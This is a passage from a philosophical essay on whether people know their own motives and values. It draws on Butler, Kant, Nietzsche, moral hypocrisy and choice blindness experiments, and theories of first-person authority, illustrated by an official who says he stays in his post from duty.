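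Butler also notices that concern for oneself can have the opposite effect and produce "the utmost diffidence and distrust of ourselves", which is closer to the case of the woman who searches her messages for lies. He thinks being this hard on oneself is admirable if done in order to improve, but a weakness if done mostly to look better.

### How the belief could grow and last

The official may have been right about his motives at first. After the flood the archive needed him, and he worked through the nights to save it. He also liked having everyone depend on him. When the move came up, he remembered being needed and felt that pleasure again, which he could easily mistake for satisfaction at being useful.

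After that, he would notice evidence that he is needed more than evidence that he isn't. He remembers the deputy who misfiled a treaty, but not the month when he was ill and the archive ran smoothly. He also creates some of this evidence by keeping his deputies away from budgets and ministers, which leaves them unprepared to replace him. "They couldn't manage without me" may by now be true and well supported, which makes it much easier for him to believe that he stays because they need him.

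He probably applies a stricter standard to others. When the head of a neighbouring museum clings to office at seventy-two, he calls it vanity and doesn't ask whether that man also has floods or ministers to deal with. Butler's remedies include imagining someone else in your place and asking what an enemy who knew you well would be most likely to say. The official could answer that question immediately, though Butler allows that he might be innocent.

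Other people may help sustain the belief. MacKenzie's *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* discusses the singer Florence Foster Jenkins, who thought she was an accomplished soprano but could not carry a tune. She was a capable pianist and judged other people's performances without difficulty, but she surrounded herself with flatterers and blamed bad reviews on professional jealousy. Similarly, the head of an archive has staff who owe him their jobs, and he can easily call his critics ambitious.

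### Kant's "dear self"

Butler thinks an honest man can find out a good deal about himself by looking in the right place. Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, doubts that self-examination could ever settle what moved someone to act. If someone makes a great sacrifice, examines himself as carefully as he can, and finds nothing but duty that could have moved him to it, Kant thinks he still can't safely conclude that duty did. The real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love, and we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. An action's moral worth depends on its inner principle, which nobody can see. Kant grants that most of what people do conforms to duty, but he keeps running into "the dear self" when he looks more closely at their aims.

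Kant sets a high standard by asking whether we can be completely certain that an action rested on duty alone. The official could fall short of it and still be mostly right about himself. And if nobody can fully know a person's motives, as Kant argues, the colleagues who criticize the official can't be certain that he stays for the power.

Kant wants to show that we can't derive morality from examples of good conduct, since any example might be a false one. He says that we owe our friends honesty even if there has never been an honest friend. He isn't arguing that everyone is selfish, but he does give a general reason to distrust people's claims that they act from duty. He doesn't explain how a particular person comes to make a false one.

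### Nietzsche on condemnation and power

Friedrich Nietzsche is suspicious of moral judgement. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he calls moral condemnation the "favourite revenge" of intellectually shallow people on those who are less shallow. It compensates them for having fewer gifts, and they are glad of a standard that makes the gifted their equals. Nietzsche also writes about people too weak to take revenge, who call their weakness patience and describe the revenge they hope for as the triumph of righteousness.

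Nietzsche uses the word *ressentiment* for the festering resentment of people who cannot get their way. Reginster, in *The Will to Nothingness*, interprets it as a sign that someone needs the world to reflect his will, a need rooted in a drive toward power. On this reading, Christian morality is well suited to serving that need. According to *Nietzsche on Ressentiment and Valuation*, people who hold values out of ressentiment deceive themselves, and Nietzsche objects to them rather than to the values. Someone could therefore praise justice for a bad reason and still be right that justice is good.

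Nietzsche supports these diagnoses with a general view of the mind, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*. He thinks a person's actions result from a struggle among drives, and that the person can barely name even the cruder ones. In his view, what the person calls his motive accompanies the action without causing it. One of his arguments is that a thought comes when "it" wishes and not when "I" wish, so something other than conscious thought must determine what we think and do.

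This argument seems too quick, because conscious thoughts may have unconscious causes and still affect what we do. Nietzsche also says that every action is unknowable, which makes it hard to see how he can know that the moralist wants revenge. He could answer that he reads moral judgements as symptoms, as a doctor can diagnose a patient who doesn't know what is wrong with him. But a doctor can check the diagnosis with further tests. Even if a moral view would serve someone's wish for power, he may not hold it for that reason.

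Unlike most of Nietzsche's moralists, the official has power, but like them he condemns others. When a capable deputy asks about the succession, he calls her a careerist, and the board stops considering her. He may sincerely dislike careerism, but calling her a careerist has kept him in office for another year.

### Deceiving oneself with or without a plan

Philosophers disagree about how people deceive themselves. MacKenzie divides their theories into two types. *Intentionalist* theories model self-deception on one person deceiving another. But a deceiver knows the truth, so the official would have to know that he wants power in order to hide it from himself, and he could hardly fall for a trick he knew he was playing. Intentionalists therefore suppose that the self is divided, so that one part can mislead another.

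On *anti-intentionalist* theories, he doesn't need a plan to deceive himself. He wants it to be true that he serves from duty, and the wish affects how he treats the evidence. He asks whether a deputy's success might have been luck, but doesn't ask this about his own. MacKenzie leans towards this type of theory. Its advantage is that neither he nor any part of him has to believe the truth first.

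The official keeps his deputies away from exactly the tasks that might show that he could be spared. Such precision may suggest that he knows the truth and plans to avoid it, but a suspicion would be enough to guide him. Butler compares self-deceivers to people who are running through their fortunes and stop looking at their accounts because they know, in a general way, that things are bad. They can then say truthfully that they didn't know how much they owed. Butler thinks that self-deceivers usually have a similar suspicion about themselves. It would be enough to make the official change the subject whenever somebody mentions the succession, without his ever deciding to deceive himself.

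The disagreement affects how close he is to the liar. If part of him knows that he wants power and conceals it from the rest of him, his claim to be acting from duty is a kind of lie to himself. If desire has only biased his judgement, he is more like a father who overrates his son's piano playing.

MacKenzie adds that people deceive themselves about things connected to their values. In her own example, she has believed for more than five years that she will soon watch an acclaimed art film, because she wants to be someone who appreciates such films. She has no such illusions about a baking show, although she wants to watch it much more. Likewise, the official has strong reason to deceive himself about why he is still in his post, but none to deceive himself about how he takes his coffee.

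MacKenzie extends this to unwelcome beliefs. A hypochondriac who thinks every freckle is cancer shows how much she values her health. The scrupulous woman's suspicion that she is dishonest might have a similar source, though on MacKenzie's account it would then also be evidence that she values honesty.

### The coin and the raffle ticket

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people would cheat and still think well of themselves. They told each participant to divide two tasks between herself and another person, who would never meet her or know that she had decided. One task earned a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing (Sie 2015, *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*).

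*In a very different voice* reports three of these studies, with 80 female undergraduates in all. When the researchers didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 participants took the better task. Only one said afterwards that this was moral, so the participants in this condition don't seem to have deceived themselves.

In the next study, the researchers suggested that participants could flip a coin to be fair. Ten of the 20 did, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would favour nine or more of ten participants in only about one in a hundred experiments, so some of them almost certainly ignored or reinterpreted the result. Yet Sie reports that participants who took the better task after using the coin rated the morality of their choice 7.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.56 for people who hadn't used it.

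The participants who flipped the coin might have confused which side meant what. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, therefore labelled the sides, but the results were no fairer. They became fair when participants made the choice in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves. The researchers concluded that the cheats had avoided comparing their conduct with their standards, much as Butler's spendthrifts avoid their accounts.

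When nobody had mentioned a fair procedure beforehand, participants who faced the mirror tended instead to adjust their standards to fit their conduct. In one small group, four people said the most moral choice was to give oneself the better task, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, found no support for the idea that the high ratings came from people who won the flip honestly. When the researchers secretly watched the flips, according to Sie, those who cheated rated themselves 5.56 on average, against 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping. But 5.56 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the cheaters seem to have been only half convinced, as Butler would have expected.

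Some of them may have been pretending. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, ran three studies with a total of 256 people, using a game in which one player divides money with another. Participants were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Hypocrisy was also associated with valuing conformity, which suggests a wish to look moral to others. The researchers concluded that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. That conclusion may be too strong, since people can prefer an arrangement because it lets them cheat and not admit this to themselves.

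Sie describes an experiment by Batson and his colleagues that suggests the opposite. Participants could have the experimenter flip the coin, so that they could not cheat. Of those who chose to use a coin, 80 per cent let the experimenter flip it, so most of them apparently meant to be fair. The figure fell to 25 per cent when poor work on the worse task would bring mild electric shocks, and half the participants in that version gave themselves the better task. Batson and his colleagues called this *overpowered integrity*, meaning that people intend to be fair but give up that intention when being fair requires a large sacrifice.

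Sie doubts that taking the better task was wrong. If two people kneel to pick up a stranger's spilled groceries and see an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it seems fair to give each a chance at it. But someone who sees it before anyone else arrives doesn't owe a latecomer a coin toss. Participants choosing alone might reasonably have felt like the person who got there first. In Sie's view, the researchers' talk of fairness led participants to profess a principle they didn't live by and perhaps didn't need to. The mirror may even have helped some of them see this.

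Sie's objection makes it less clear that these people were hypocrites, but they may still have deceived themselves about their motives. If Sie is right, they cared so much about being moral that some fooled themselves over a principle they had no duty to follow. The experiments used small groups and had only a raffle ticket at stake, but they show that a person can credit herself with using a fair procedure while making sure that she wins. An official who sets up an open search for his successor and then decides that none of the candidates is good enough may be doing the same.

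### Stories about power

Other psychologists have tried to measure the wish for power without asking people about it. They show someone a few ambiguous pictures, ask for a short story about each, and count how often the characters try to control, impress or influence others. McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger (1989) argued in *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* that the motives measured this way, which they called *implicit*, are better at predicting what people do spontaneously over long periods, while the motives people report on questionnaires are better at predicting deliberate choices in a particular situation. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence*, pooled many studies and found that the two kinds of measure agreed only weakly.

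The measures might simply be poor, since random error in either one pulls a correlation towards zero. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the measures and a reliability of 1 means no random error. For example, if the stories had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32.

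But this much measurement error could not hide close agreement. With the same reliabilities, a perfect underlying correlation would still be measured as about 0.63. The stories would have to be almost pure noise to hide it, and then they could not predict behavior. The low agreement probably means that the two methods measure different things.

The questionnaire answers could still be true. The official might report his aims accurately and also have a strong implicit power motive he doesn't know about. His stories might be full of power struggles because he sits through them every week. We also can't tell from low agreement across a group which of its members are wrong about themselves. But low agreement does make it more plausible that a man could honestly report little interest in power while regularly arranging his life to keep it.

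### He may value both

Suppose the official comes to accept that he stayed on mainly because he likes being in charge. He might still be right to say that he values duty. He slept in the building for a week after the flood. He may refuse favours to friends and answer letters from schoolchildren even when nobody would notice if he didn't. He may act from duty in most of what he does, and put being in charge first only when duty would require him to leave.

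MacKenzie would take the official's self-deception as further evidence that he values duty, because a man who didn't care about duty would have nothing to hide from himself. She distinguishes the values a person *endorses*, roughly those he believes in and wants to live by, from those he *embodies* in what he does. One of her examples is a man who believes he stays with his partner out of love but really stays for security. MacKenzie thinks he embodies the value of security but endorses staying only for love, which is why the truth would hurt, and so it would be wrong to conclude that he values only security. The official would similarly endorse duty and, at least where retirement is concerned, embody a love of power.

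MacKenzie's use of "valuing" makes this conclusion rather easy to reach. In her paper the word normally means endorsement, so almost anyone who sincerely believes in duty and wants to live by it counts as valuing it. If valuing also requires feelings and a readiness to act, the case that the official values duty also depends on his week in the flooded building. His self-deception could show only that he wants to be a dutiful man, as Jenkins wanted to be a great singer. He could want that without caring much what happens to the archive.

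If an official values both duty and power, "I value duty" is true, and he is wrong only about which of them keeps him in his post. He would be wrong about his values if he also said that he didn't value power. But people can be moved by something without valuing it. Someone who weeps at the opera and is embarrassed by it may not value opera. Similarly, if the official is ashamed whenever he notices himself enjoying his position, he may want power without valuing it. In that case he is mistaken about why he stays, but not about his values.

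## How often do people misreport their own motives and values?

The official may be wrong about why he stays in his post and still be right that he values duty. Psychologists have studied mistakes about motives far more than mistakes about values, and people sometimes cite findings about motives as if they proved the same about values. It helps to separate three questions: whether a person knows what caused a particular choice, whether she knows her opinion on an issue, such as whether the state may read private email, and whether she knows what she values over many years. A man may be unable to say why he snapped at his daughter on Tuesday, have no firm view about email, and still know how much his daughter matters to him.

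### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in a shop, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought the interviewer was mad.

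If position did decide the matter, these people were *confabulating*, or sincerely giving a false explanation of their own conduct or state. The philosopher John Doris, in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, describes a much stranger case from medicine. A paralysed patient, unaware of her paralysis, explained why her arm wouldn't move by saying "I have never been very ambidextrous". She also said that the medical students had been prodding her all day and she didn't want to use it. Doris thinks healthy people do something similar, though he admits the parallel is imperfect.

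Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, rather than by looking back at how they decided. They would cite a stocking's weave rather than its place on a table, because only the weave seems a plausible reason for liking it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may just be applying a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after a quick check that the people she most dislikes weren't there.

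If this is right, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's judgements about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results, and had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had seen no file, guessed what the effects would be.

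For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for how much they liked her (−0.31), her sympathy (0.14), and her flexibility (0.11), and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report doesn't prove introspection, because people can be right about themselves by applying a theory that happens to fit.

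In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that position was probably only an indirect cause of people's choices in the stocking experiment. Suppose people look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. With four identical pairs, they will end up with the one on the right. A shopper who then says she chose for quality describes her rule correctly, although she is wrong that her pair was better. Similarly, a hiring panel may tend to appoint the last candidate it interviews even if no one on it cares about the interview order. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that a habit of shopping around might explain the result.

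*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a related distinction between a decision and its psychological causes. On this view, researchers who think the stocking case discredits introspection have confused introspecting on a decision with reasoning about what caused it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In several experiments, the hidden influence may have been only one of multiple causes, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more.

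They also conceded that people know more than observers do about their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans". A person's values are more like these than like the causes of a single choice, so the experiment is relevant to why the scrupulous woman checks, but hardly at all to whether she values honesty.

### A hundred choices between homes

Later experiments did find that people can explain their own choices better than observers can. The largest recent test is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. In two of the studies, each person made a hundred choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

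Participants then said how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers used a computer model to estimate these weights from the choices alone, and compared the two sets for each person. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, their average prediction was 0.44, and only three of them guessed as high as 0.80.

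These results may differ from older work partly because earlier researchers assumed that everybody weighs all the features and adds up the results. Only 40 per cent of these participants chose that way. Many used a shortcut, such as looking at a single feature, and it is easy to report caring only about size. But leaving out the people who used one feature lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

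People were less accurate at reporting which shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got the whole combination right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

In the remaining two studies, observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing accurately how that person had chosen. They were less accurate than the choosers themselves, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers must have known something they couldn't have learned from watching their own choices or from common sense about renting. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, but they acknowledge that it might also have come from memories of earlier choices, or from private theories such as "I'm the kind of person who would hate a small home".

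These results count heavily against the idea that people are generally ignorant of why they choose as they do. But the conditions were favourable, because the features were set out in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants also had little to hide, since few people's self-respect depends on how much they care about kitchens. Morris and colleagues expect more obstacles in social choices, where people may prefer not to know about their own biases. The official's situation is much more like those choices. Experiments under less favourable conditions still have some value. Sher and Winkielman (2014) grant that the evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the questions researchers use to test awareness, but they think critics have understated that evidence.

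Accuracy also varied widely between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Participants took many other tests, including questionnaires about how much insight they thought they had into themselves, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. Some of the variation may be noise, because each person's score was based on only nine features. Still, if feeling insightful doesn't predict accuracy about homes and films, the official's confidence in his own explanation should not reassure his colleagues.

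A perfect score on this task would not show that someone knows their own values. A renter may know that she gave the kitchen a lot of weight without knowing whether she loves cooking or wants to impress her guests.

### Defending the opposite opinion

Swedish researchers have studied how well people know their own choices and opinions by secretly changing what those people had chosen or said. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment, in which participants looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other one.

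Participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) compared the words people used to explain their real choices of faces with those they used to explain the swapped ones, and found very few differences. People may often invent reasons for their real choices too, or they may just praise any face they are looking at in much the same words.

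These experiments concern single choices between strangers' faces. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested opinions instead. In the study, 160 people filled in a paper survey on a clipboard, rating how far they agreed with moral statements. Some statements were general principles and others concerned current disputes, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale. As participants turned the pages, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and came away, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed with a ban on surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

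The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Each person was shown two reversed statements, and 69 per cent failed to notice at least one reversal. Just over half argued without reservation, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, they altered some of the participants' answers about political issues. Participants in the first experiment corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their ratings had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for those answers.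 The second experiment gave the same results, and people who were more involved in politics were no better at spotting the changes.

These participants misremembered which answer they had given a few minutes before. It is harder to tell whether they were also wrong about their opinions, because that depends on whether they had any. A man who has opposed surveillance for years, but defends it because his questionnaire appears to show that he supports it, misdescribes an attitude he already has. A man who had never thought about surveillance before the survey may have had no attitude to misdescribe, and may have formed one while explaining the answer.

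The shift a week later fits the second possibility better, because a settled opinion should return once the clipboard is gone. But people can also change a real opinion without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students who thought they had freely chosen to write an essay against their own view moved towards the view in the essay. Asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said their view had been the same, while other students recalled their earlier opinions without trouble. The students who changed reported their current view correctly but misremembered their earlier one.

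Other findings suggest that people can keep their original attitude after their answer is altered. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina with political statements, found that people were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Their voting intentions didn't change. How easily the researchers could alter an answer depended on how confident people had been in it and how strongly they had agreed with the statement.

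Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked some participants to think about why they liked or disliked various posters, then let everyone choose one to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from the rest, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people think of the reasons that are easy to put into words, then adopt an opinion that fits them. For example, someone may like a Monet but, when she tries to say why, think only of some unpleasant colours and a rather boring haystack. She chooses another poster, but her original preference later returns and she wishes she had taken the Monet.

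That is an error about an evaluation she already had, and she made it by thinking sincerely about her reasons. But it was small and temporary. To show the same thing about values, researchers would have to find people who had treated something as important for years but sincerely denied valuing it, or who sincerely claimed to value something they had long treated as unimportant. A card trick is unlikely to show this. If somebody altered the scrupulous woman's questionnaire to say that honesty didn't matter to her, she would probably notice.

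### Rating one's own values

Many studies of lasting values use questionnaires developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He distinguishes ten broad kinds of value, including power, achievement, benevolence, tradition and security, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, tend to conflict. In one version of the questionnaire, people rate how important each of several dozen items is as a guiding principle in their lives. In another, they read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them. Because some people rate everything highly, researchers usually compare each rating with the person's own average to see which values that person puts first.

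Such a rating may express an evaluative belief rather than what someone values. The official might give responsibility the top mark because he thinks, as most people do, that it is very important. Asking how similar he is to a person who likes being in charge gets closer to what he values, but also gives him more opportunity to flatter himself.

People's ratings of their own values can be checked against ratings by others who know them well. *A Comparison of Self–Other Agreement in Personal Values Versus the Big Five Personality Traits* (Dobewall et al., 2014) found that the two agreed more than would be expected by chance, but far from perfectly.

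Such agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation. The official's wife may rate him as dutiful because she has heard about his duty for thirty years. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since she could be the one who is mistaken.

The correlation between people's self-ratings and someone else's ratings of them is also only a limited guide to how closely the two match for a particular person. If both sets of ratings of some value follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, they will place a share of arccos(*r*)/π of people in opposite halves of the group, with the angle in radians. That share is a third at a correlation of 0.5 and about a fifth at 0.8. Many of these people will be close to the middle, where a small difference between the ratings is enough to put them in opposite halves, but others will be further away.

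People's accounts of their values can also be checked against their behaviour. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that express those values, as reported by themselves and by people who knew them. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation (valuing novelty and excitement), moderate for power, hedonism, self-direction and concern for everyone's welfare, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

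Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains the difference. Nearly everyone helps a colleague who has dropped her papers, including people who don't much care about her, so helping does little to distinguish those who value kindness most. Few people feel the same pressure to go parachuting. The difference is therefore not good evidence that people are especially ignorant of how much they value kindness. Weak links between values and behavior can also come from lack of money or time, a stronger competing value, or weakness of will like that of the man who never opens his Greek textbook.

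People can misreport their values even when their ratings of those values predict their behaviour very well. For example, someone may rate tradition highly and go to church every week, but go because he values the company rather than the tradition.

### One voter and a thousand voters

Doris uses experimental findings to cast doubt on any one person's explanation of why she acted. His favourite example is the order of names on a ballot paper, since candidates at the top can gain several percentage points. Hardly any voter would give a candidate's position on the ballot as her reason for voting for them, or accept it as a good reason if she found out that it had influenced her. Doris uses the term *defeater* for a cause of someone's conduct that she wouldn't recognise as a reason for it.

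Suppose a candidate wins 50 per cent of the vote when her name is listed first and would have won 47 per cent if it were listed lower. Then at least three voters in every hundred, or 6 per cent of her supporters, chose her because of her place on the list. All her supporters can give reasons for their choice, such as her tax policy or her honesty, and nobody can tell from those reasons which of them the list swayed.

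Doris argues that effects as small as 6 per cent can matter a great deal. He notes that the correlation between taking aspirin regularly and avoiding a heart attack is only about 0.02, and that between smoking and getting lung cancer within 25 years is about 0.08. Small influences can also add up. If ten independent influences each had a 6 per cent chance of deciding someone's vote, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 46 per cent. But the voting figures are invented, and real influences may overlap or cancel each other out.

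Doris argues that we usually can't rule out that arbitrary influences decided what someone did in a given case. He doesn't claim to know how often they do. Most behaviour takes place where no psychologist is watching, and he says any argument about the frequencies is bound to be a bad one. He is arguing against philosophers who think people are responsible for an action only if they understand why they did it. If they were right, we could rarely be confident that anyone was responsible for anything, so Doris prefers to give up the requirement. A man who says something hurtful and thinks he is just being honest may really be acting from cruelty, and we can still blame him for it.

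Many well-known findings in social psychology have failed to replicate. Doris accepts this and recommends caution, but he thinks the argument doesn't depend on any one result. If the ballot effect turned out not to exist, he would have plenty of other examples. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that there are any hidden influences, but a weaker defence of the idea that they are everywhere, because each finding that fails leaves one fewer influence to worry about.

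Doris argues that since some arbitrary influences affect what we do, there may be many more, and together they may be powerful. In *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, Vargas (2018) responds by repeating this argument almost word for word, with rational influences in place of arbitrary ones. On this version, since some good reasons affect what we do, there may be many more, including reasons we aren't aware of, and for all we know, any decision might involve many of them.

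Vargas adds that actions usually have many causes. To show that someone didn't act for a good reason, one would have to show that none of the causes was a reason she would accept as sufficient, not just that one of them was silly. A voter may have admired a candidate's tax policy for months, hesitated in the booth between two candidates she liked, and picked that one partly because the name was listed first. If she says she chose the candidate because of the tax policy, her explanation is incomplete, but it isn't a confabulation.

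This makes the frequency of hidden influences important after all. *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits* makes a similar objection to Doris, citing a laboratory task in which people name the ink colour of printed words. They name red ink faster when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". Someone may not know that the word is slowing her down, but she still knows that she is naming colours, and why. How much such ignorance matters depends on how extensive it is.

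Vargas seems right that the ballot effect does very little to settle whether people mostly act for reasons they would accept. Doris is right that one person's sincere word can't rule out a hidden influence, but being unable to rule one out is not in itself a reason to suspect one. The official's colleagues do have a reason to suspect one, because of how he treats his deputies.

The ballot effect is also a poor comparison for the official's case. The effect is surprising because nobody wants to choose a candidate for being listed first, whereas people do want power. Doris distinguishes desires that make sense to the person who has them from influences like ballot order. Batson's coin experiments are closer to the official's case because the participants had something to gain from misunderstanding themselves.

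A vote decided by ballot order wouldn't show that the voter was wrong about her values either. She may know what she values in a politician but have failed to apply it to that vote. Errors about the causes of single choices are well documented, and at least some people can be talked out of an opinion without noticing, but these findings don't establish how often people are wrong about their lasting values. To measure that, researchers would need to know what people really value, independently of what they say, and then count the mismatches. Friends' ratings and records of behaviour are only rough substitutes for that knowledge.

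Even if most people describe their values well, the woman and the official could be exceptions. Whether the official is mistaken depends much more on what he did when a good successor applied than on how accurate other people are on average.

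## Do people have special authority about their own values?

The official's colleagues look at how he treated a good successor because they no longer take his word for what he cares about. Usually, people do take each other's word for this. If a neighbour says she values honesty, nobody asks how she found out, and anyone who answered "No, you don't" would need a very good reason. They could disagree with her about whether the local school is excellent without seeming rude.

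Some philosophers think this custom is more than politeness. They argue that people could not reason or cooperate as they do if they were usually wrong about their own attitudes.

### The case against widespread error

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker imagined a rational person who was "self-blind", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains. She has ordinary beliefs and feelings, and knows what beliefs and feelings are, but can't recognise her own. She couldn't tell anyone what she believed, so she could hardly work with other people. She might watch herself take an aspirin without realising that she was in pain. Shoemaker concluded that no rational person could be like this. Critics reply that the argument may require people to be more rational than they are.

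Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, relies on the more modest assumption that people sometimes make up their minds by thinking. Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours own a dog, weigh the evidence and conclude that they do. If you then had to find out in some other way whether you believed it, there would have been little point in weighing the evidence. So people must generally be entitled to treat their conclusions as their beliefs. Moran adds that this ability is "partial, fragile, and imperfect".

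These arguments are strongest for beliefs and intentions. They apply to values to some extent, since friends could hardly plan a holiday together if what they said they cared about were unrelated to what they enjoyed. But people can manage with more error about their values than about their plans. It is soon clear whether someone who says she is taking the six o'clock train is on it, whereas it may take years to notice that a man who says he values his old friends never calls them.

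It also sounds odd to say "I value honesty, but is it true that I do?" Part of the oddness comes from asserting something and immediately questioning it, which sounds odd even when the subject isn't someone's mind, as in "The museum is open on Mondays, but is it?" But the speaker can explain her doubt about the museum by adding that she got the information from an old guidebook. If she says "I value honesty, or so my diary suggests," she sounds as if she were talking about someone else.

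Philosophers compare such remarks with G. E. Moore's famous sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. Dorit Bar-On gives a similar example about desire, "Tea please! But I don't want any tea." Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, explains that a speaker who says "I believe it is raining" normally both attributes a belief to herself and endorses it as true. Moore's sentence endorses the claim that it is raining while denying the belief. Likewise, a person who says "I value honesty" normally takes a stand in favour of honesty as well as describing herself. If she immediately asks whether the description is true, she seems to abandon the stand.

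The oddness shows how people normally use these words, but it doesn't show that what they say is true, since a self-deceived man would find it just as odd to question himself this way.

### Avowals as expressions

One explanation of first-person authority, often traced to Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that saying "I'm in pain" is like wincing. Someone who winces isn't reporting a pain she found by looking inward, so it would be silly to ask for her evidence. Chrisman (2009), in *Expressivism, Truth, and (Self-) Knowledge*, calls the general view *avowal expressivism*. On this view, statements such as "I want tea" or "I love you" express the desire or the love itself, not a belief that one has it.

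On the most radical version, such statements are no more true or false than "ouch". That is hard to accept for values, because "she values honesty" can be true or false, and it would be strange if the same claim were neither when she made it herself. Bar-On's version, which she calls neo-expressivism, avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that "I'm so happy!" makes a claim about the speaker but comes directly from her happiness, much as a smile does. Other people presume the claim is true for that reason, not because they think she has observed herself carefully.

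Bar-On allows for mistakes by distinguishing expressing pain from expressing one's own pain. A nervous dental patient who cries out before the drill touches him expresses pain, but he isn't expressing his own pain, because he has none.

It is less clear how words could directly express a value, since a value is a lasting attitude rather than a passing feeling. Some statements do seem to work this way. A mother who learns that her son has cheated a customer and bursts out "I can't stand that sort of thing" isn't reporting the result of an inquiry into her values. But people often talk about their values in job interviews or after a long pause, and the more carefully they choose their words, the less those words resemble a spontaneous reaction such as a wince.

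The scrupulous woman isn't choosing her words carefully when she tells her husband in tears that honesty matters to her more than anything. But she may be expressing dread rather than a commitment to honesty. If so, she is like the patient in the dentist's chair, using words that normally express one state when she is in another. Her husband can't tell which state she is in from her words or her tears, and perhaps she can't tell either.

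Even if expressivism is right, it gives no authority to the official's "I stay out of duty" or to the woman's claim that she checks because she values honesty, though it might give some to "I love this place", said in a flooded basement at three in the morning. The official and the woman are explaining their conduct, and expressing a state doesn't provide that kind of explanation. A wince, for example, expresses pain without identifying its cause.

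### Asking whether it is worth valuing

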